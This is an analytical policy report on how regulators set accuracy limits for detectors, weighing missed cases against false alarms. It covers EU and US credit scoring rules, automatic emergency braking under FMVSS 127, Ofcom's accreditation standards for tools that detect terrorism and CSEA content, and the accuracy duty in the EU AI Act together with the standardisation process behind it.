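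The GDPR permits automated decisions of this kind if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for a human to intervene, put their case and contest the result, unless a law authorises the decision and sets its own safeguards. In February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that the applicant must be able to understand how the company used their data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula does not meet this requirement. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human review of an automated credit assessment. The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

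These rights help most when the data are wrong. Suppose an applicant's file wrongly shows an unpaid phone bill, which puts the predicted risk at 8%. If a reviewer deletes the entry and the risk falls to 4%, it is below the bank's 6.25% cut-off and the applicant gets the loan. Someone with an accurate file and an 8% risk will probably be refused again, because the reviewer works for the same bank and applies the same R.

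The directive sets something like a threshold by forbidding lending unless the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. If "likely" means more than a 50% chance, that implies R = 1, which is far more permissive than the bank's own rule. This requirement protects borrowers from loans they can't afford but doesn't help applicants whom a bank wrongly turns away.

### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

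A lender finds out who repays only among the people it lends to. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the lender accepts 700. Of those, 28 default. The lender has no repayment records for the 300 it refused. The table shows three possibilities, all of which fit the lender's records.

| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | Defaults avoided | Sound borrowers refused | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
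|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 285 | 35% | 30% |
| 15% | 45 | 255 | 62% | 28% |
| 40% | 120 | 180 | 81% | 21% |

The bank knows how many false negatives it has but must guess the number of false positives, and it needs that guess to calculate either rate. At R = 15, avoiding 15 defaults justifies only 225 wrongful refusals. The bank made 285, so the refusals in the first row did more harm than good. The German data also lack outcomes for refused applicants, since they include only people who got a loan. Regulation B calls for a comparison of creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants, but no lender has complete data for that comparison.

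Statisticians have several partial remedies, called "reject inference". The simplest is to assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same recorded characteristics. This fails if loan officers refused people for good reasons that the data don't include. More elaborate models estimate selection and repayment together, but they need assumptions about refused applicants that the bank can't test on its own records. Credit agencies can show how some refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, but those loans may have had different terms, and some applicants got no loan at all.

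The most reliable way to measure wrongful refusals is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. If 15% of them default, the bank will lose about €70,000 on 100 such loans, and its estimate of the default rate will still be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. Testing people just above the cut-off is much cheaper. Lending to a hundred applicants with a 7% risk would cost about €6,000, and these are also the people for whom a small change in R could change the decision. A regulator that wanted this information could reasonably require large lenders to run a small trial of this kind.

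### The search for a less discriminatory model

Until recently, American discrimination law indirectly limited the lender's choice of weights. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the recent change, traces the "effects test" in Regulation B to 1977. Under this test, a neutral-looking practice that fell harder on a protected group could be illegal even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need as well.

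Suppose model A misses 10 defaults and refuses 100 sound borrowers, while model B misses 11 and refuses 85. At R = 15, each costs the bank 250 units. If most of the extra refusals under A fall on black applicants, the bank has no business reason to prefer A. If B instead misses 12 defaults, it costs 265 units, which is €7,500 more than A at €500 a unit, and someone has to decide whether B still meets the need "as well". The law gave no figure for how much more B could cost. The effects test could therefore settle the choice between nearly tied models, but the lender still set R.

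In January 2025, CFPB examiners reported that automated searches had found possible alternatives to some card lenders' models, with smaller disparities and comparable predictive performance. Three months later, an executive order directed federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact.

The CFPB published its new rule on 22 April 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for liability based on disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using the theory in supervision and enforcement.

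The CFPB argues that the Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, doesn't authorise claims based on effects alone. Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, told Bloomberg Government that the rule was "an open invitation" to big companies to discriminate by race, though he thought courts might reject it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) also calls it unclear whether judges, who don't have to defer to the agency's reading of the statute, will agree with it.

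The duty to consider alternatives now depends on the type of loan and the state. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that states such as New Jersey have their own rules. The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and most car finance. A card lender in a state without such a rule can keep model A even if it would lose nothing by switching to B, and the CFPB will not ask whether it looked for B.

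## What happens when the law itself demands a detector?

A clinic that distrusts IDx-DR doesn't have to buy it, and a bank can still send loan applications to a person. Some laws remove that choice by requiring a detector or letting a regulator order one. A US rule from 2024 requires carmakers to fit brakes that detect an imminent crash. In Britain, a regulator can order a social network or messaging app to scan for terrorism and child-abuse content. The American regulator chose to test products for errors and the British one chose to examine the maker's evidence about them, but neither stated how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.

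### Automatic brakes in American cars

In 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require automatic emergency braking in all new passenger vehicles. These systems use cameras, radar or other sensors to detect an imminent crash, and they brake if the driver doesn't. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided how well they must work. Its rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), is usually called FMVSS 127.

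Twenty manufacturers had promised in 2016 to make automatic braking standard, and about 90% of light vehicles built in 2022 already had some form of it. But the promise covered only low speeds, while the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h (25 mph), and 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. NHTSA therefore added tests at higher speeds and at night.

| Test | Speed of the car | Requirement |
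|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | up to 80 km/h | no contact |
| Vehicle ahead, driver brakes too weakly | up to 100 km/h | no contact |
| Pedestrian dummy, in daylight and darkness | up to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario | no contact |
| Steel plate lying in the road | 80 km/h | less than 0.25 g of added braking |
| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | less than 0.25 g of added braking |

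The last two tests are for false alarms. Road crews lay steel plates over trenches, and the metal can reflect radar strongly enough to look like an obstacle. The braking limit is 0.25 g, or a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A car braking just under that limit loses almost 9 km/h every second, which is a noticeable tug but well short of a hard emergency stop at roughly 0.8 to 1 g.

### Why avoiding every crash means braking earlier

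A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. To avoid a stationary obstacle, it must start braking at least v/2a seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle. With braking of about 0.8 g, a car at 40 km/h must start at least 0.7 seconds ahead and needs about 8 metres to stop. At 80 km/h, with the same braking, it needs 1.4 seconds and 31 metres.

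Doubling the speed therefore doubles how far ahead the software has to predict. In the extra 0.7 seconds, the car in front might finish turning off the road, a pedestrian might stop at the kerb, or the driver might steer around the obstacle. A system that waits through those 0.7 seconds will have fewer false alarms, but it will hit the obstacle if none of these things happens.

The no-contact requirement makes waiting to brake riskier for the manufacturer. A system that avoids contact in 99% of runs has a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without contact. To pass reliably, a manufacturer needs a larger safety margin, and the simplest way to get one is to brake earlier. Better sensors could also provide that margin without adding false alarms, but they may cost more.

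The main American trade group for carmakers, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, made this argument to Congress in June 2024. It wrote that the requirement to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) was practically impossible to meet with available technology. It warned that cars would brake much earlier than other drivers expected and that more drivers would run into the car in front. In January 2025 it asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

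NHTSA had tested cars from the 2019 and 2020 model years and found that many could repeatedly avoid a vehicle or a pedestrian dummy, even at speeds above those in its existing test procedures. These results are good evidence against the claim that the requirement is impossible to meet, at least for the conditions NHTSA tried. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because a car that stops for every dummy on a test track may still brake for shadows on the road. The 2024 rule gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small ones until 2030, which leaves time to improve the sensors.

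There is also a good argument against letting car buyers set the balance. A driver feels every false alarm, while pedestrian braking mostly protects people outside the car. NHTSA raised this point when it doubted that the market would spread pedestrian braking as quickly as braking for other vehicles. A buyer who thinks mainly about their own comfort may therefore prefer a lower R than a pedestrian would.

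### Can two tests limit a rare false alarm?

Suppose NHTSA drives a car over the steel plate 20 times and the car never brakes too hard. That result shows only, with 95% confidence, that the car's false alarm rate on that plate is no higher than about 14%. More runs would narrow the range, but they would not test how the car responds to bridges, bends, steam from a drain or a plastic bag. When NHTSA proposed the tests in 2023, it acknowledged that they were not comprehensive and described them as a baseline.

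Even very rare false alarms matter because Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. If the rule eventually added one needless braking per 10,000 miles, or about one a year for a typical driver, there would be 300 million a year across the country. If one in 10,000 of those injured somebody, they would cause 30,000 injuries a year. NHTSA estimates that the rule will prevent 24,321 non-fatal injuries and save at least 362 lives a year. With one needless braking per 100,000 miles and the same injury rate, false alarms would cause about 3,000 injuries a year, and the rule would clearly do more good than harm.

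The same figures give a rough break-even for R. Leaving aside the lives saved, 300 million needless brakings for 24,321 prevented injuries is about 12,300 per injury. The rule would then be worthwhile only if an injury is worse than 12,300 needless brakings, including any crashes they cause. At the lower false alarm rate, the break-even is about 1,230. These false alarm rates are hypothetical, but the calculation shows that measuring needless braking per mile would be more useful than another test on a steel plate.

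Measuring how often cars brake needlessly is feasible. If test cars drove 300,000 miles on ordinary roads without braking needlessly, we could be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per 100,000 miles. A hundred cars could cover that distance by driving 3,000 miles each. The result would depend on the choice of roads and weather, and somebody would have to judge whether each braking was needed, but those problems seem manageable.

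NHTSA considered requiring manufacturers to document that they had followed recognised engineering processes for avoiding false alarms, or requiring cars to store data about when the brakes activated, instead of using its false-alarm tests. It kept the tests. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and an inspector can measure braking of 0.25 g more objectively than the quality of a company's paperwork. The case against stored data is less convincing, at least if the data would supplement the tests, because data from millions of cars could show how often false alarms happen in situations that nobody thought to test.

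For now, NHTSA's other safeguard is its power to treat needless braking as a safety defect and seek a recall. In 2024 it was investigating complaints of sudden braking in nearly three million Hondas. This covers situations the tests miss, but the agency can act only after drivers have experienced false alarms. There is also no fixed rate at which needless braking becomes a defect.

The 2021 law also ordered a rule on detecting drunk and otherwise impaired drivers, and Congress left even more undecided in this case. The technology must "accurately identify" impairment and then prevent or limit driving, but the law gives no figure for accuracy. Suppose drivers make 500 million trips a day, nearly all of them sober. A detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly stop about 500,000 trips a day. A false alarm could also strand someone on the way to hospital, which is much worse than a moment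 of unexpected braking. By the law's first deadline for a final rule, in November 2024, NHTSA had published only a preliminary request for comments.

### The British power to order scanning

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, send an online service a "Technology Notice", which can require it to use a particular detection product if Ofcom considers this necessary and proportionate. The power covers terrorism content only when it is shared publicly, but it covers child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content in private messages too.

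A false alarm can do a lot of harm here. In 2022, The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, the company closed his account, and the police investigated him before clearing him. A missed case can leave a child in the hands of an abuser or keep images of past abuse in circulation. Choosing any R for these products therefore means weighing two serious harms to different people.

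As a safeguard, the Act requires accreditation, which means Ofcom, or someone it appoints, must first find that a product meets "minimum standards of accuracy". Ofcom advises on those standards, and the Secretary of State, a government minister, approves and publishes them. Ofcom says the safeguard was meant to reduce the risk of wrongly identifying legal content. For CSEA, a notice can instead require a service to make its best efforts to develop or find technology that meets the standards.

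### An audit instead of a test

In its December 2024 consultation, *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content*, Ofcom asked for views on two options for assessing products. The first was an audit, in which developers would submit evidence about their products and an assessor would score it. The second would add an independent test for products that passed the audit. An assessor would run products of the same type on the same data and accredit those that met thresholds on selected measures.

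Even those thresholds would not have been fixed in law. Ofcom proposed to calculate them from the results of the products that applied, so that the best performers would pass. The Secretary of State would have approved the method but not the numbers. This would have kept the standard in line with available technology, but the limit would have depended on who applied. If every applicant wrongly flagged at least one legal image in 1,000, the best of them could still have passed, even if that rate was far too high for private messages.

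Ofcom's May 2026 advice dropped the independent test, as MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported. Ofcom's reasons include the cost to itself and to developers. Developers also don't have to apply, so an expensive test might leave it with few accredited products to choose from. Ofcom says it tried to recommend standards that were proportionate and "not unduly high".

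The Secretary of State published the standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Ofcom had said in its *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025) that the process for accrediting products would follow publication. A notice can't require a service to use an unaccredited product.

### How the scoring works

The draft that Ofcom sent to the Secretary of State, annexed to its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), has four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Each principle has several objectives, each with a set of questions. An assessor gives an answer 5 points if the evidence is "robust and comprehensive", 1 point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or seems misleading. The points become a score out of 100, where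 100 means full marks on every question.

| Level | Pass mark | Full-mark answers needed if all the others get 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 80 | three-quarters |
| Each other objective | 40 | a quarter |
| Each principle | 60 | half |
| Overall | 60 | half |

Ofcom has published five sample questions for "Performance metrics", the objective that covers detection errors. With five questions, the maximum is 25 points and the pass mark is 20, so a product needs full marks on at least four. A product with full marks on three questions and one point on each of the other two would score 17, or 68 out of 100, and fail.

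With those questions, a developer could also get zero for one answer and still pass with full marks on the other four. The first question asks for overall performance, including the false positive rate, which Ofcom calls a mandatory metric. By the arithmetic alone, a developer who failed to supply that rate could still score 80. An assessor might reject the application anyway, since the objective itself calls for an evaluation of the false positive rate. Ofcom has said the samples are only illustrations, and it could remove the doubt by requiring at least 1 point on the first question.

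The draft's overall score gives 30% weight to each of the first three principles and 10% to maintainability. These weights can't affect who passes, because every principle must score at least 60 on its own, and any weighted average of those scores is also at least 60. The draft doesn't set the relative weight of missed cases and false alarms, which could make a large difference to the result.

### What full marks would show

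The draft sets no maximum false positive rate and no minimum sensitivity. It defines the false positive rate but not false negatives. The developer's results must show that the product can detect the illegal content, so a product that never flagged anything should fail. Beyond that, the developer uses its own results to decide whether the product suits its intended setting, and the assessor scores the evidence for that decision.

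This can favour a worse detector with better-documented testing. Suppose tool A wrongly flags 1% of legal images, and its developer has had this figure independently checked on large and varied datasets. Tool B wrongly flags 0.01%, but its developer has tested it on only a few types of image. On the sample question about overall performance, A could get 5 points and B only 1.

Suppose that a service handles 100 million images a day, of which 1,000 are illegal, and that both tools find 95% of the illegal ones. The table shows the expected results if both tools' false positive rates stayed the same in use.

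| Tool | Illegal images found | Legal images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| B | 950 | about 10,000 | about 9% |

Someone reviewing A's flags would see about 1,000 legal images for each illegal one. On a private messaging service, many of the legal images would be family or intimate photographs. B would do far better, though its 10,000 wrong flags a day would still be a lot.

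Ofcom has good reason to value the evidence so highly, because a low error rate from a poor test proves little, and B's rate might be much worse on images its developer never tried. But a high error rate found by a thorough test should count against a product, and the draft sets no rate at which it must. One assessor might refuse full marks to a developer who called tool A suitable, but another could reasonably disagree.

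The right limit also depends on what happens after a flag. In its sample application form, Ofcom asks whether people are meant to review all, some or none of the flagged content. If trained staff check every flag before anything else happens, a false alarm takes some of their time and intrudes on the user's privacy. If the software removes content automatically, a false alarm also silences the user. Those setting the standard could put a stricter limit on false positives for products that remove content automatically, without knowing which service will use them.

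### What the police, companies and campaigners asked for

Respondents to the consultation disagreed about test data, which affects whether anyone can compare two products. The National Crime Agency (NCA), the police body that receives reports of online child abuse, wanted test datasets with a stated ratio of illegal to harmless material. It also said that testing every product on the same datasets, including real abuse images, could build trust in the results.

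Ofcom agreed that the mix of harmful and harmless content matters and that most content on real services is harmless, but it didn't require a fixed ratio or a common dataset. It argued that even if it did, it couldn't easily tell whether developers had run the tests honestly. This is a fair objection to having developers test their own products on a common dataset, but it is a stronger argument for the independent test that Ofcom had just rejected, because the same doubt applies to any figures developers submit to an audit. The audit reduces the problem by giving full marks on the main performance question only to independently verified results.

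Google wanted more freedom over which measures to submit. It said performance figures for UK users alone could be hard to provide, and it asked Ofcom to accept measures companies already report under the EU's Digital Services Act. Ofcom replied that figures from other countries were acceptable and that the EU reports could be useful evidence. This saves companies work, but it makes comparison harder still, since two developers can submit different measures based on different users and data.

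X asked for continuous evaluation, including on X itself, because a product that works on hypothetical services might not work on a real one. Ofcom answered that it doesn't yet know at the accreditation stage where a product will be used. Before issuing a notice, it would consider whether to test the product's compatibility with the particular service and would look at evidence on false positives.

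The civil-liberties groups Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group had a broader objection and wanted accreditation to include a human rights impact assessment. X and others argued that end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, cannot be scanned without compromising the encryption. Ofcom declined to exclude any type of technology in advance. It said the standards already protect users' rights and that it would assess the effects on privacy and free expression before sending a notice.

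The privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was more favourable. It thought a robust minimum standard would support data protection law's requirements for fairness and accuracy, and it expects the products to comply fully with that law. Ofcom reserved the right not to consider a product that a court or the privacy regulator had found was developed unlawfully.

Ofcom repeatedly answers that it will look at the details before issuing a notice. This has some merit, because the best balance between the two errors depends on how much illegal material a service carries and whether the messages are private. But it means that the standards do little of what Parliament intended them to do. A user who wants to know how many legal images a scanner may wrongly flag must wait for Ofcom to assess a particular service, and the draft sets no number that the user or the service could hold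 Ofcom to.

### The legal case for a number

The same issue arose in Ofcom's separate codes of practice, which recommend measures that many services can adopt to meet their duties under the Act. In 2025, Ofcom proposed that certain larger platforms assess whether suitable automated tools exist for detecting fraud, grooming, child-abuse images and some other illegal content, and use any that do. Under the draft, the platforms were to strike an "appropriate balance between precision and recall". Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

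The lawyer Graham Smith criticised this in *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), an article for SCL, a British society for technology law. Smith pointed out that the draft left each company to decide how accurate its software must be, how many false positives were acceptable and how much of the flagged content people should review. One service could accept 5% of its flags being wrong and a similar service could accept 40%, and both could comply by considering the factors Ofcom listed. Ofcom acknowledged that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services.

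Smith's main argument comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the law can restrict free expression only if the restriction is clear enough for people to predict how it will affect them. A court checks this before it considers whether the restriction is proportionate. A fixed limit on wrongful removals would pass the clarity test even if far too lenient, and a court could then decide whether it was proportionate. Smith doubts that, without a number, users could predict the effect on their posts or a court could judge whether that effect was justified.

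This seems right about large differences between similar services, though even with a number, nobody could know in advance which posts would be among the 1% that a tool gets wrong. Smith also concedes that Ofcom is in a difficult position, because it has to be specific enough for users and courts without dictating the details of changing technology. A maximum share of wrong removals would do that fairly well, since it limits errors and leaves companies free to choose the software.

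The question is becoming more pressing as the duties grow. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* announced stronger rules requiring sites and apps to introduce more robust measures against such material.

### Is there really no precedent?

Ofcom describes its accreditation scheme as unique, saying that it knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit tools for detecting terrorism or CSEA content, or to set minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom may well be right if the last phrase refers to the same tools. But lawmakers have set error limits for other detectors, so the lack of precedent for these tools is a weak reason to leave such limits out.

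EU law, for example, limits both missed cases and false alarms for HIV tests, and NHTSA's rule limits needless braking. The American safety standard for smoke alarms, which many building codes adopt, also tests for both errors. An alarm must sound before smoke from burning foam gets too thick, but must not go off too early while a hamburger cooks. Ofcom also looked outside its own field in 2023, when it commissioned a consultancy to study 11 accreditation schemes in five industries.

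Detectors for illegal online content are in some ways harder to test than diagnostic tests for viruses. Countries define terrorism differently, and the same video can be propaganda in one post and news reporting in another. Few developers can lawfully hold images of child abuse to test on. People who share illegal material also deliberately change it to evade detection.

These problems mostly affect the measurement of sensitivity. To measure false positives, a tester needs only legal material, which is plentiful. If a product scanned three million varied legal images without flagging any, the tester could be 95% confident that its false positive rate on that type of material was below one in a million. The service with 100 million images a day would then wrongly flag at most about 100 a day. The test set should include the pictures most likely to cause mistakes, such as medical photographs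 and families on a beach, and the tester should keep the set secret from developers.

A limit on false positives would need a minimum sensitivity beside it, or a product that flagged almost nothing would have an advantage. Setting that minimum is also possible for known child-abuse images. Many tools detect them by comparing a digital fingerprint of each image with a list of fingerprints of known material. British police had 2.1 million unique images in their Child Abuse Image Database by March 2019, so an authorised tester could check what share of altered copies a tool recognises. Setting a minimum for new images and terrorism content would be harder, and Ofcom could reasonably start without one.

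## What does the EU AI Act leave to the developer?

Ofcom's standards cover a single kind of detector, but the EU's AI Act applies one accuracy duty to high-risk systems as different as melanoma detectors, credit-scoring models and software that watches for cheating in exams. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and sets no figure for missed cases or false alarms. The provider decides first what level is appropriate, and in most cases nobody outside the company has to approve that decision before the system goes on sale.

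### What the Act means by accuracy

When the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to work out the details, it defined accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". It warned them not to confuse this with the statistical measure of the same name, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report. The wider meaning rules out the program that labels every photograph "no melanoma", which can't do the task. It helps less in choosing between two working systems when one misses fewer cancers and the other raises fewer false alarms.

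Article 9 also requires the provider to manage risk by reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes that judgment, but the provider makes it first because the duty falls on the provider.

The provider must judge the risk from each hazard and the overall risk of the system. To judge each hazard separately, it only has to decide how many missed cases and how many false alarms are tolerable, which works like setting a pair of acceptance limits. To judge the overall risk, it has to add the two risks together, which is hard to do without some idea of the cost ratio, R. The duty therefore seems to call for a cost ratio, though the text contains no such term.

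The harms the Act covers also differ from the losses in a bank's accounts. A default costs the bank money, but that loss doesn't threaten anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. Wrongful refusals may well do so if they fall mostly on a protected group, but the Act doesn't specify how much weight the bank must give them. The bank could record the risk, judge it acceptable and keep the R of 15 that it calculated from its own profits and losses.

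The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. In its technical documentation, it must justify the metrics for this system and give the expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups of people it will be used on. It must also explain what it designed the system "to optimise for", and a candid answer would come close to stating R. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the existing technical standards prescribe what form a justification should take. A provider could write only that missed cases matter more than false alarms in cancer screening, which would be true whether R was 2 or 200.

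### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Legal scholars have paid little attention to the accuracy duty. In their April 2026 analysis, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use melanoma detection to illustrate four choices a provider has to make: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result is good enough. They argue that each choice includes a judgement about which errors matter.

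The choice of metric can leave one type of error uncounted. Precision, for example, does not include the melanomas that a system misses. One remedy is to multiply the penalty for one type of error by a factor that serves the same purpose as R. The team's worry about weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service applies to any such factor. Some philosophers hold that values like these are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale.

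That is a serious objection to claiming that one value of R is correct, but a weaker one to disclosing R. Even someone who rejects a common scale will probably agree that it would be wrong to let a patient die to save one appointment, or to biopsy a million healthy people to find one melanoma. A wide range of ratios between those extremes may be defensible. A provider could state the ratio that its threshold implies and explain why it is defensible, without presenting it as the value of a life.

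Combining several metrics in one score can hide the weights from the provider too. The F-score combines precision and sensitivity, with a setting, β, for how much sensitivity counts. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β isn't linear. The weight it gives a missed case also depends on how well the model performs. If a model is well calibrated and its highest achievable score is F, it reaches that score by flagging every case with a probability above F/(1 + β²). With β = 2 and a highest score of 0.5, the threshold is 10%, so R = 9. If the provider improves the model until its highest score is 0.8, the threshold rises to 16% and R falls to 5.25, which cuts the weight of a missed melanoma by over 40% without any change to β.

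The team recommends reporting each metric separately, which avoids this problem. The Act requires separate figures for groups of people but doesn't explicitly require them for different metrics. A provider that reports metrics separately still has to set a minimum for each, which involves the same judgement.

The choice of test patients determines whose missed cases anyone will notice. A test set can have the right proportions of women and of black patients and still include hardly any black women. Suppose it contains 200 melanomas, of which five are from black women. Even if the system finds all five, its miss rate for black women could still be as high as about 45%, at 95% confidence. A provider needs more such patients to get a better estimate, and the Act doesn't specify how precise the estimate must be.

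The last choice is the acceptance limit. An obvious benchmark is a human doing the same job, but the provider must still choose between an average dermatologist and the best one, and decide whether the software has to do better on every metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software replacing dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while a lower level may be enough for software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. The comparison gives a clear answer only when either the software or the dermatologists produce both fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms, and neither did in the DERM-003 trial.

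The team concludes that uniform thresholds "cannot work" for uses as diverse as those the Act covers. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, wants standards to state acceptable levels of risk, judged against the real alternatives rather than zero risk, and expects these levels to differ between industries. These views are compatible. One number for all high-risk AI would make no sense, but a pair of limits on missed cases and false alarms in melanoma triage would be no more unusual than the pair the EU already has for HIV tests.

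### Who checks the provider's answer

For most of the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and exam monitoring, the provider assesses its own compliance. If the AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do, a notified body (an organisation that national authorities designate to assess products) must check it. The notified body could ask why a melanoma detector misses as many cases as it does, but the Act gives no figure that would justify failing the product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that outsiders may lack the access and resources to reconstruct the provider's choices.

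Deployers depend on what the provider tells them. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Deployers must follow those instructions and monitor the system's performance. A hospital could use the declared figures to calculate the cost of errors at its own R if they include sensitivity and specificity. But the Act doesn't require a common metric, so if one provider declares only an AUROC and another only sensitivity, the hospital can't compare their products this way.

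After a system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand its technical documentation. They can fine a large provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority could decide that a system lacked an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider could challenge that decision in court. No court had interpreted that requirement when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote. The first judge to do so may have to weigh missed cases against false alarms using little more than the provider's documentation and expert testimony.

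The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing them.

### The unfinished accuracy standard

EU product laws usually state a general requirement and leave the technical detail to "harmonised standards", which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to use them. But once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal duties the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

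For the AI Act, the work fell to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and their joint committee, JTC 21. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that their deadline slipped from April 2025 to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to start. The EU then postponed those duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the duties, including the one on accuracy, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as melanoma detectors.

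Some of the standards are well advanced. A July 2026 list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité includes a published standard on quality management, and CEN sent out a draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May 2026. The accuracy standard is further behind. JTC 21 had planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in a draft called prEN 18229-2, but *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows a separate Part 4 on accuracy that began only on 4 August 2026. DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft due in January 2027, but its summary now describes a standard on transparency. Accuracy seems to have moved to Part 4, which leaves just under 16 months from that part's start date to finish it before the first duties apply.

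Part 4 is unlikely to contain limits for melanoma or credit. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the earlier draft to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document, but to leave the judgements about errors to providers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies.

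In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described the checklist it will use to review finished standards. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is hard to see how an accuracy standard could do both. Each provider can choose its own R unless the standard restricts what counts as "appropriate", and doing that would mean interpreting the law.

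If a standard covers only procedure, a provider that selected, measured and documented its metrics as prescribed might also claim the presumption of conformity for its system's level of accuracy, however many cases the system missed. The Commission could prevent this by stating, when it publishes the reference to the standard, that the presumption covers the method of assessment and not the level of accuracy.

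The Commission could also write "common specifications" under the Act, as it did for HIV tests under a different law. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Common specifications may be the most practical way to get numerical limits for a few uses with well-understood errors and plenty of data.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

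In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that large technology companies dominated the drafting of the standards and that the public could not see who took part. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the standards bodies would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, because they had to help protect safety and fundamental rights.

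The Commission replied that companies' role is bound to be "central" because the work needs technical and industry expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the claim that industry dominates, but outsiders can't check it. The results are on a closed platform, the Commission holds no official statistics, and the membership list gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert. The "independents" might include consultants with industry clients. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to draft text and attend meetings, and the Commission acknowledged that groups representing consumers, workers and others struggle with the length and cost of the process.

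Opponents of the drafters have some ways to intervene. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any stakeholder in a member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard once the Commission has published its reference. However, in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by having small groups finish delayed drafts and skipping the final vote after a positive enquiry. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls these measures exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that they could undermine consensus.

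European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and that it was working to involve civil society more. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, still called for more openness.

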